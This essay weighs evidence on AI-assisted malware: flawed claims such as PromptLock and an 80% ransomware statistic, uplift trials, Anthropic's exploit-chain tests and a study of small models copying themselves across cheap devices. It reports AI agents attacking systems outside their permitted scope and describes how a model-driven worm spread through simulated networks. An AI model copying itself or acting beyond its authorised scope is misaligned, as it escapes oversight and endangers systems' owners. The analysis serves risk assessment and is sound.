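Almost everyone who reports on AI-built malware gains something if the report is dramatic. Testing companies advertise their product by breaking in, and companies that sell defences sell more when customers are frightened. An AI laboratory can cite an exploit built with its model as proof that the model is capable, though the exploit may also bring unwelcome attention from regulators. Reporters get more readers when they write about a worm that could reach a billion phones than when they write about a bug that Tencent has already fixed.

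Some people have a reason to play down these reports. Software makers want flaws in their products to seem minor, and people who debunk exaggerated claims get attention for it.

These interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't make a claim false. XBOW stood to gain a lot from announcing an attack on Chrome, and its attack worked. Most people with the skill to build or detect such tools work for a company that sells something, so dismissing every interested party would leave few sources. Confirmation from someone who would have preferred a different answer is more useful. Google's $250,000 payment is an example, since Google would surely have preferred to keep the money and have a browser that nobody could break into.

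Incentives also affect which results companies publish. If 20 companies each spend a month attacking a browser with AI and one succeeds, the public will probably hear only about the success. Readers would then overestimate how often such attempts work, even if every published report were true.

### Two claims that failed

#### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, called PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to ESET (2025), PromptLock used a freely available language model to write malicious scripts while it ran.

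PromptLock turned out to come from New York University. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out a whole ransomware attack, and that ESET learned this two days after its announcement. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* traces the confusion to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, where the team had uploaded its prototype during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work. The prototype didn't function outside the laboratory.

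ESET was right that the file was real and used a language model, and its announcement already called the file a proof of concept. But the announcement also called the threat "very real", and many readers probably took "the first AI-powered ransomware" to mean that criminals had made it.

Asking where the sample came from would have caught the mistake. ESET found the sample on a site where anyone can upload a file, so it could infer only that somebody had the file. UltraMob's samples didn't come from victims' phones either, but Osservatorio Nessuno found them in places where the public could accidentally install them.

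PromptLock's origin doesn't rule out real AI-powered ransomware. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* makes the fair point that criminals were already using AI in file encryption and extortion. But the evidence of such use has to come from cases other than PromptLock.

#### The 80% figure

A statistic about ransomware lasted longer. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks in 2024 to groups that used AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

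The paper's tables show where the number came from. The paper labels eight ransomware groups as AI users and counts every attack by those groups in 2024, from 815 by LockBit down to 74 by FunkSec. The total is 2,272 attacks, or 80.83% of 2,811. This method would count all of a group's attacks even if the group had used a chatbot only to edit one threatening email.

The 2,811 is also a problem. The paper presents it as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but another of its tables gives exactly that number for just ten groups in 2024. Those ten are the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The paper therefore seems to have calculated the eight groups' share of attacks by ten groups, leaving out every other ransomware group.

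The evidence that the eight groups used AI was thin as well. For LockBit, the paper cited CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, a government advisory from June 2023, which can't show what LockBit did in 2024. For Akira, it cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction. Its source on FunkSec, from the security firm Check Point, was at least about AI, but FunkSec accounts for less than 3% of the attacks. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

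The claim also became stronger as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to groups that use AI, but the executive summary says AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Five months later, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

Security experts then harshly criticized the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who monitors many of the groups, calling the findings "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was updating it. The school also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals increasingly use AI in ransomware attacks, that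 someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare. The 80% figure doesn't support these points, though they may be right.

A reader could have caught this by picking any one of the 815 LockBit attacks and asking what showed that AI played a part in it, or by adding up the columns in the tables. Neither check required secret code or a victim's computer.

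## How much of the work did the AI do, and how long did it take?

"Built with AI" can mean that AI wrote the code, that it made the hard decisions (such as which target to attack and when to drop an idea), or that the developers could not have built the tool without it. Only the third meaning concerns uplift, which is how much better, faster or cheaper the same people do a task with AI than without it.

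The share of a program that AI wrote can be a poor measure of how much AI helped. Suppose a skilled programmer dictates each step to a model, which writes all 5,000 lines. If the programmer could have written the program alone in two more days, the uplift is two days. Now suppose an amateur writes every line by hand, gets stuck, and would have given up if a chatbot hadn't pointed out the mistake. That program wouldn't exist without AI, even though AI wrote none of it.

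To estimate how many people can now break into a phone, we need to know the uplift. Most of the public evidence is instead about who wrote the code, because that is easier to find out.

### Signs in the code

The network-mapping script from the Huntress case of 3 June 2026 has about as many signs of AI authorship as anyone could ask for. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, which came out on 8 July according to Mascellino (2026), in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, lists them:

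- The script's title included the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Huntress thinks the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the script ran.
- It contained an example server name that the attacker was supposed to replace with a real one.
- It had five ways of finding the server that manages the network's accounts. Huntress says a human would typically pick the best one or two.
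- It printed its progress in cyan, green, red and yellow, and then made a tidy web page summarising what it had collected. A thief has little use for this, and Huntress suspects that the model added it unasked.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated", though no single sign is enough to prove that. In an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security firm HUMAN Security says that placeholder names also appear when malware authors copy example code from the internet, as they did before AI. A human might also write "fully fixed" after several failed attempts. But a short script written without AI would be unlikely to have all these features, so Huntress is very probably right.

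Kaye also looks at a script's comments and status messages. AI-written scripts often have a comment describing each function, always in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Their status messages tend to be uniform and well spelled. This is good practice in ordinary software, but Kaye says malware authors don't normally bother.

Such signs are often missing. Before most programs run, a compiler translates the code into machine instructions and drops the comments. An author can also delete the comments or ask the model not to write any. Kaye says that, to her knowledge, she hasn't taken apart malware written fully by AI in her current job, but with so many signs missing, she might not have recognized it.

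The signs are also easy to fake. A skilled group could add emojis and chatty comments to make investigators look for an amateur, and someone selling "AI-built" malware could do the same to advertise it. Because people copy code from one another, a script with obvious signs of AI may also come from someone who has never used a chatbot.

These signs mostly expose careless attackers, because careful ones remove them. An attacker who forgets to replace an example server name probably makes other mistakes too. Investigators who rely on these signs will therefore tend to conclude that AI malware is the work of amateurs, even if experts use AI just as much.

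The Huntress case also shows that we can learn little about uplift from knowing that AI wrote a tool. AI almost certainly wrote the script, but attackers have had ready-made tools for mapping networks for years, and this intruder used one later in the same break-in. The script's main advantage was probably its novelty, since security software recognises the popular tools. That could help an intruder go unnoticed, but this intruder was already inside the network.

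### The files behind VoidLink

Investigators can learn much more from a developer's own files. The best example is VoidLink, malware for the Linux servers that run many cloud services. Investigators first judged it from the code, and then the developer's files leaked.

The cloud-security company Sysdig examined VoidLink's code, including some comments that survived because one version carried part of its own source code. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published on 16 January, put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%, citing perfectly consistent messages across all parts of the program and the name "John Doe" in dummy data. But it also found precise technical comments in Chinese and deep knowledge of how Linux works. Sysdig's best guess was that a skilled developer had supplied the expertise and architecture and used AI for routine parts.

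Check Point at first thought a coordinated team had built VoidLink over several months, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). Its researchers then found a folder that the developer had left on a server open to anyone. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that the folder held work schedules, coding rules and test reports for three apparently fictional teams of programmers. An AI model had written the plan, probably for a single developer, who then had an AI agent carry it out in TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding tool from ByteDance. The finished code followed the coding rules so closely that Check Point had little doubt about where it came from.

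Check Point also gave the leaked plan to a version of the same tool, and the model produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This is good evidence that AI could have written the code from the plan, but not that a beginner could have come up with the plan.

The files contain mixed evidence about who made the hard decisions. The developer gave the model a small existing codebase and a document about the architecture. The model turned these into a detailed design, and the developer tested the results and refined the instructions. Sysdig was right that AI had helped and that the developer was skilled, but it probably underestimated how much of the design came from the model.

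The files can't show what this developer would have managed without AI. VoidLink had more than 88,000 lines of code a week after the earliest plan, or over 12,500 lines a day, which is far more than anyone can write by hand. But models tend to write a lot of code, and an expert working alone without AI might have built a shorter program that did the same job, or adapted someone else's. Check Point says AI let one person do what used to take a team. That is plausible, but no one has compared this developer's work with and without AI.

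Check Point now advises analysts to assume that AI helped build any malware they find, even without visible signs. This is a sensible assumption for planning a defence, but using it to count AI-built malware would mean counting all malware.

Leaks like VoidLink's depend on an attacker's mistake, but there have been others. Sophos, another security company, found partly AI-written scripts on an attacker's device, along with a set-up for testing malware against security products. A law-abiding company can choose to publish its plans and logs once the software maker has fixed the flaws, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker.

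### Who made the hard decisions

A session log records what a person typed, what the agent did next and when. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such logs and screen recordings to study 20 people who each spent eight hours breaking into a practice network with an AI agent. The participants intervened 1,131 times, an average of about once every eight or nine minutes per person. In 48% of the interventions the person told the agent what to do next, and in 21% the person restricted or stopped it. After about a third of the interventions, the agent changed its line of attack.

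Some of these changes determined the outcome. When the researchers let the same agent work alone, it kept attacking one web application and found many valid flaws, but never got into the internal network. One participant's agent also began with that application, but when it stalled, the participant moved it to a different one, and it got into the network from there.

Agents told two other participants that nothing promising was left to try. One asked for a broader search, and the agent found another way in, while the other believed the agent and stopped. AI did nearly all the technical work in all these sessions, so "AI did 95% of it" might be a fair description of each, but it would leave out the decisions that separated success from failure.

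Security testers report something similar. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with security testing experience, almost all of them in mainland China. Of the 159 who had used AI for testing in the past year, 87% said they still had to intervene. Sixty of the 159 said they mostly give the AI a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps, and 46 of those 60 still intervene.

Logs are limited evidence because a company can publish the session that makes its product look best, and because a log leaves out what the person knew before typing. The prompt "Try the other application" could be a lucky guess or the result of ten years' experience, and the log would look the same.

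### What a stated time leaves out

Companies tend to start the clock when the successful attempt began. XBOW's six days, for example, followed months of preparation. A stated time can leave out:

- earlier research on the target
- building the tools and test machines that the agents use
- targets that the team tried and abandoned
- code reused from older projects
- hours that experts spent steering the model, if the company counts only the time the agents ran

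In an invented example, a company announces that three people broke into a browser in six days. They worked ten hours a day, or 180 hours between them. Before that, they spent 120 hours on set-up, and they gave up on four other targets after 60 hours each.

| Work in the invented example | Hours |
|---|---|
| The successful attempt: three people for six ten-hour days | 180 |
| Set-up | 120 |
| Four abandoned targets at 60 hours each | 240 |
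| Total | 540 |

The total is three times the headline figure. At the same pace, the three people would have needed 18 days instead of six.

A newcomer with the same skills should expect to spend about 540 hours. The company's own next break-in might take 420 hours, because the set-up is done but attempts on some targets will probably fail again. The 180-hour figure would apply only if the team knew in advance that an attempt would succeed, which nobody does.

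An incomplete count also distorts comparisons with the past. Suppose the same job took 1,620 hours before AI, including set-up and failures. The team would seem nine times faster with AI if we used the incomplete count of 180 hours, but only three times faster if we used the full count of 540. Companies often compare a carefully logged success with a guess about how long such projects used to take, and that guess may well include everything that went wrong.

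Check Point's digest describes VoidLink as a 30-week effort for three teams, finished in under a week. Both figures are questionable. The 30 weeks come from AI-written plans for teams that apparently never existed, so nobody measured how long human teams would have taken. An earlier plan gave 20 weeks. The earliest leaked plan dates from 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December shows a working program, but this was only a first version, and the developer kept adding to it.

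The starting date is also disputed. Cisco Talos reported VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before the earliest plan. Talos suggests that the leaked plans were for version 2.0 and that the early victims had version 1.0. Pedro Drimel Neto of Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that Check Point had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September and couldn't verify activity outside its own data.

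If Talos is right, the widely reported week of work went into rebuilding a tool that already worked. Sysdig took the "v3" labels on parts of the program as a sign of AI, but a program that had been through earlier versions might have such labels too. Talos still thinks AI made a big difference, because it puts the reported development time at around two months and says a small team would have struggled to work that fast without an AI coding tool.

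### How to measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people with AI to similar people without it. They can recruit volunteers, randomly choose who gets AI, and give everyone the same task and time limit. They should report results for novices and experts separately, because the average gain may not match either group's. If AI raises novices' success rate from 0% to 40% and leaves experts at 80%, the average gain in an evenly split group is 20 percentage points, even though novices gained 40 and experts gained none. Having the AI try the task alone also helps show whether the people contribute anything.

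The lottery matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest called NeuroGrid, in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them. But the teams had registered as one or the other. If better hackers were more eager to try AI agents, their teams might have done better anyway.

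#### A trial that aged within months

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent randomised trials. The research organisation RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from beginning to end, and half of the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

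The trial found little clear evidence that AI helped participants. On the easiest attack, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and the share of technically skilled participants who finished was 5 points higher. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technically skilled participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

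A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, so this result doesn't show that AI was useless. The speed figures need extra care because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. An attacker using a model without such safeguards might have gained more.

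The result was soon out of date. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, while participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung.

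Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is probably close to the truth, but they didn't test the agent with a new group of novices. Researchers who had already run a trial on the same challenges operated it, and they would have been better than novices at noticing when something had gone wrong. In one case, a model also built on progress left by a different model. Still, these problems are far too small to explain the difference between almost nobody finishing in eight hours and the agent finishing in under an hour.

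#### Forty testers with a newer agent

Yu and colleagues ran the most informative trial so far, because it used an agent and not just a chatbot. It had 40 participants, including the 20 whose logs they studied. The researchers matched participants into pairs, mainly by their experience of security testing, and randomly chose who in each pair got AI. The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model they chose partly because it rarely refused permitted security work. Experts scored each valid finding for severity.

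| | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got findings inside the internal network | 13 | 3 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted area | 15 | 2 | Yes |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. The share of people who got into the internal network rose from 15% to 65%. This result is more useful than the scores for judging risk, because an intruder with one route to the valuable data is more dangerous than one who has found 22 flaws on the outer servers.

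The AI alone scored above each group's average but never got inside, so the people evidently added something. It's hard to tell how much from a single run, since the AI might have picked a better target in a second one. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 used the same way in. Two people without AI got in by a route that worked for nobody in the AI group. AI helped most people a lot, but the highest score went to someone without it.

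The AI group also attacked systems outside the permitted area 505 times, compared with 8 times for the other group. This would be a serious problem for a legitimate testing company. A criminal wouldn't mind breaking the rules, but careless attacks might attract attention.

The trial used one practice network and one AI model, and it didn't report separate results for novices and experts. A number like "15% to 65%" therefore shouldn't be applied to other targets. Nearly everyone might get into an easier network without help, and perhaps nobody would get into a harder one even with help.

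#### Do novices or experts gain more?

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 novices with 24 experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Each participant worked on two programs and had AI for one of them, chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding the code by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the AI's false statements sometimes misled them when they looked for vulnerabilities.

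This fits the hints in RAND's trial that novices gain more. It seems to conflict with Cisco Talos' view that what attackers get out of AI depends largely on their skill, and with VoidLink, where a capable developer apparently gained a lot. The size of the task may explain the difference. Basque and colleagues recruited participants in 2024 and 2025 and gave them an assistant for jobs such as summarising a piece of code, which an expert can already do. But even an expert who knows exactly what to write needs a long time to produce 88,000 lines. A novice could get as much code from the same agent, but might not notice if half of it was useless.

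If that is right, AI helps novices most with short tasks that experts find easy, and experts most with long projects that need someone to choose the direction. Better agents will probably make more of those choices themselves, as the newer models did on RAND's challenges.

The claims by Calif and XBOW are about experts who spent days or weeks on some of the best-defended software in the world. None of these trials tested that kind of work. A company could test it by giving its teams similar targets, choosing half the teams at random to use AI, and counting every hour, including those spent on targets that nobody cracked. Few companies are likely to do this, because they would have to pay half their experts to work for months without their best tools.

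## Do controlled tests and real attacks show the same thing?

Calif and XBOW picked their own targets and published their own successes, so evidence from people with no stake in those reports would be better. Some of that evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give an AI model a task and record what happens, and some comes from attacks on real victims.

Controlled tests seem to show a greater threat than real attacks do. In tests during 2026, AI models wrote exploits for up-to-date browsers and servers with little human help, but only 12 of Palo Alto Networks' 405 AI-linked malware samples had reached its customers' computers. Much of this difference arises because the testers and Palo Alto Networks collected data at different times and counted different things.

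### Five exploit chains from an unreleased model

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes five exploit chains that an unreleased research model built in the laboratory. The Hacker News explained what each chain does and looked for public records of the fixes.

| Target | What an attacker could do | What the attacker needs | Fix |
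|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Run code on the computer | The user opens a web page | 20 October 2026 |
| Safari | Read data from other sites where the user is signed in, such as email or a bank | The user opens a web page | 29 June 2026, for iPhones and iPads |
| Android | Copy photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself | Fixed, by Anthropic's account |
| Windows | Crash a server, again and again | A server that accepts HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol | April 2026 |
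| Linux | Take full control of a server | A server that accepts connections through multipath TCP, an optional networking feature | 15 October 2026 |

Of the five working exploit chains, only the Chrome and Linux chains let an attacker run programs on a distant machine. The Android chain would help someone who had stolen a phone. The Windows chain could shut down a company's website without stealing anything from it. The Linux chain works only on servers that use one particular feature, but on those servers it is probably the most dangerous of the five, because nobody has to log in or click on anything.

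The Chrome chain is the most similar to XBOW's. It opened the calculator on an ordinary Mac within seconds of a page loading, much as XBOW's did on Windows. Two teams using models from different companies escaped Chrome's sandboxes within a few months of each other, which makes it less likely that XBOW's result was a fluke. However, Anthropic is not a small company and had a model that nobody else could use.

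Anthropic says the model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step. Even a little involvement can matter a lot, as it did when a participant in Yu and colleagues' trial redirected a stalled agent.

Outsiders can confirm more about the flaws. Google's release notes credit "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" with some of the Chrome fixes, and Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude. Anthropic says it reported 62 Chrome flaws that Google had fixed by 20 October, that all were rated high or critical, and that 13 of them let an attacker escape a sandbox. Google's notes credit Anthropic with only some of the 62. The public record of the Windows flaw names no finder, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix.

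The Chrome fix came out a week before Anthropic's post, and the Linux fix 12 days before it. Many organisations take longer than that to update their servers, so attackers could still have used these n-days against them when the post appeared.

### Tests that count the failures too

A list of five successes doesn't show how often a model fails.

Anthropic did count attempts in an earlier test. The test used flaws that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then repeated the test with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Calif used on the Mac. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

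These exploits only had to work against that one part of Firefox, without the rest of the browser around it, so they fell far short of a break-in on somebody's computer. The 181 also counts successful attempts, many of them presumably at the same flaws, rather than separate ways into Firefox. But a jump from 2 to 181 is hard to explain unless the newer model was much better at the task.

Another test by Anthropic is more useful for judging risk because it started from published software fixes, which any attacker can get and study to try to work out the original flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent fixes and had it try to build exploits for the old versions without human help.

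| Fixes | Number tried | Working exploits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| The core of Windows | 21 | 8 | 38% |

The samples are small, so the rates are rough. Even if the 18 Firefox fixes were typical, the rate for all such fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 66%. But an attacker who needs only one working exploit can tolerate ten failures. The Windows exploits, like Calif's Mac exploit, only help someone who already has access to the computer.

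Anthropic says its public models can build exploits too when it turns off their safeguards. So whether ordinary criminals can use AI to build exploits depends partly on how hard those safeguards are to bypass and how far open-weight models lag behind.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to combine those blocks into a complete attack. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for sharing the model only with selected companies, through Project Glasswing.

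These tests mostly cover writing the exploit, the second of the six stages from a flaw to a harm. Anthropic acknowledges that other stages also take time and resources, but argues that a shortage of experts historically held up this stage the most, and that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away". If so, speeding up this stage matters more than speeding up any other. But no defender was trying to stop the model in these tests, so Anthropic's figures don't measure how often it would have succeeded against one.

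RAND's challenges cover more of an attack, so Claude Code's success on them is some evidence that models can handle several stages in a row, at least on a simulated network.

### Thousands of flaws and 217 fixes

Defenders can use these models too, and Project Glasswing was meant to give them a head start. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found that the project had led to 217 fixes after seven months, although its participants had reported thousands of flaws. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, about 89% of the reports had not yet led to a fix.

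Some of those reports may be duplicates or false alarms, and any count based on public records would miss fixes like the Android one. But the true number of fixes would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion. A model that finds flaws helps defenders only as fast as people can fix them. Until a flaw is fixed, an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. If a model can turn two in five fixes into exploits, people who take a month to install updates are in more danger than they used to be.

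### Malware that carries its own AI model

Anthropic's other October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), got alarming headlines on weaker evidence. Zhou and Freeman warn that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, but no small model did this in their tests.

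They tested parts of the process separately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes most of the experiments:

- To see whether cheap hardware could run a model at all, the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory, but together they ran the model slowly.
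- A model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The largest models may have over 5 trillion.
- The researchers planted an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence.
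- When small models left notes for their later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

The researchers ran a fairly small model on TV boxes and watched a larger one spread between cloud computers, but they have not shown a single model doing both.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying models could be possible soon after. Progress could slow, however. Even if the forecast is right, little may change in practice, because matching GLM-5.2 would only show that a small model can spread through a simplified network.

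Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed." He complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told those programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The complaint about instructions is not very convincing, since a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. The missing passwords matter much more. Some cheap devices do require no password, but the study would be more alarming if the researchers had measured how many.

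Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, raises a different objection. Copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which someone watching a company's network would probably notice. This is a good reason to doubt that the most powerful models will spread this way soon, but it applies less to small models on household devices, because there is much less to copy and few people monitor those devices' internet traffic. Watkins is more worried about human attackers who use AI.

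Before this study, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had used a benchmark called RepliBench to test seven leading models on the skills that self-copying requires. The best models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access, and none could do everything. AISI also cautioned that a model might pass every separate task and still fail to carry out the whole process. The small models in Anthropic's study had this problem, while GLM-5.2 mostly overcame it.

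A worm of this kind would also be slow. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take 60 days to grow from one device to a million, while a worm like WeWorm might need only hours. Two months would give defenders a good chance to notice it, but no single company could block it on its servers, as Tencent could with WeWorm. So far, both this worm and the university prototype that Scientific American covered have spread only through simulated networks.

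### Twelve files out of 405

The best-known figure from real attacks comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which found that only about 3% of AI-linked malware reached customers' computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) explains how the researchers got this figure, and the explanation resolves most of the apparent conflict with all these tests.

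They began with 405 files from their own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. They included any file in which AI was part of the malware, the delivery or merely the branding, so a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could be included because its filename contained "ChatGPT". They then searched records from customers' computers for those exact files and found 12. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis found 15 to 20, or about 4%.

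Most of the other files were never meant to reach a victim. The largest group was researchers' demonstrations, including some ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address nobody can withdraw money from. Other files came from companies testing their own defences, and a third group was ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. The 3% is therefore not a success rate, because we don't know how many of the 405 files were used in real attacks.

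The 12 are a mixed group too. Most are versions of the FunkSec ransomware, which several researchers think was written partly with AI. (Unit 42's text gives seven versions, but its table lists eight, which matches the total of 12.) Unit 42 included another file, which posed as part of a security program, because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait, but the file itself could have been written without AI.

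A count of files also doesn't show how widely each one spread. A fake recipe app turned up in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, yet it counts as one file out of 405. Unit 42 says its products blocked the app everywhere. If the app had got through, it could have done more damage than all the other files combined.

#### What Unit 42 could not see

The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025. They predate the VoidLink plans, PromptLock and every model in the Anthropic tests described here. The report came out in August 2026 and has that month in its title, so many readers will have taken the 3% to describe 2026.

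The records also cover only organisations that use Palo Alto's software. These customers pay for fairly advanced protection, so they are probably harder to break into than a dentist's office or a home computer.

The researchers also identified each file by its hash, which matches only exact copies, so the search would have missed any of the 405 files that an attacker had altered even slightly before using it. AI makes such variants easier to produce. Unit 42 thinks FunkSec's developers probably used it to produce seven versions in six days.

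A more basic problem is that the data set includes only files that somebody had already linked to AI. It would leave out malware that an expert wrote with AI and then cleaned of obvious signs of AI use. It would also leave out attacks that involve no malicious file, such as one in which an agent logs in with a stolen password and uses the tools it finds.

Unit 42 concludes that "the AI component does not evade detection" and that existing defences caught every sample that tried to reach a customer. This is reassuring about the samples it collected, but the data set could not have included malware that everyone failed to notice, which is the kind that would prove Unit 42 wrong. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto, which sells those defences.

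### Attacks that investigators have seen since

Reports from 2026 look much more like the tests. In May, Google reported on the first known AI-developed zero-day exploit. In September, it reported that a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents divide up the work, had taken thousands of credentials in under six hours. In November, it reported on a system that turned published fixes into exploits without human input.

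The November report fits well with Anthropic's test, in which a model did the same for 16 of 39 fixes. The September report comes closer to showing real harm, because stolen usernames and passwords are worth money to criminals. But the number stolen is a poor measure of the system's capability. Thousands could come from a single badly protected database or from a long series of separate break-ins, which would require much more capability.

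These findings show what is possible but not how common it is. "First known" also depends on what investigators can recognise. If an earlier attacker had used AI to find a zero-day and left no trace of the AI, the exploit would have been recorded as an ordinary one.

IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes another such attack, in which an AI agent tried to break into more than 400 targets. As with the Al Jazeera devices, this figure counts targets, and the number of successful break-ins could be far smaller.

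Unit 42's leaders don't seem reassured by their own 3% figure either. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, senior vice president Sam Rubin calls the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity", citing the company's tests of leading models and criminals' use of commercial AI tools. This doesn't really conflict with the count, which stops in mid-2025. But a company that sells defences gains from both messages, because customers can take the count as a sign that its products work and the warning as a sign that they need more protection.

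### Does AI malware fail, or do investigators miss it?

There are two possible explanations for why the tests look so much more alarming than the count. The first is that, as Kovacs wrote in a headline, AI speeds up malware development but not its success rate. On this view, AI has made malware easy to write, but getting it past a defender is as hard as before. The second is that AI may often help attackers succeed, but investigators are least likely to recognise its use in successful attacks, so these cases are undercounted.

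Undercounting could make attacks that use AI look much less successful than they are. In an invented example, criminals use AI in 1,000 attacks, of which 200 succeed. Careless attackers fail more often and leave more signs of AI, so investigators recognise AI in 40% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. They would count 320 failures and 10 successes, a success rate of about 3% when the true rate is 20%.

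| | Attacks that used AI | Investigators recognise AI in |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 800 | 320 |
| Succeeded | 200 | 10 |
| Success rate | 20% | 3% |

An honest investigator would report that 3% of AI attacks succeed, when the true rate is 20%. In general:

apparent successes per failure = true successes per failure × (chance of recognising AI in a success ÷ chance of recognising it in a failure)

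The example has one success for every four failures. Investigators are an eighth as likely to recognise AI in a success as in a failure, so the AI cases they identify include one success for every 32 failures.

Nobody knows the real chances, and the bias could be in the opposite direction. Filters automatically block many failed attacks that no human looks at, while experts may spend weeks studying a serious break-in. If investigators are therefore better at recognising AI in successful attacks, the apparent success rate will be too high.

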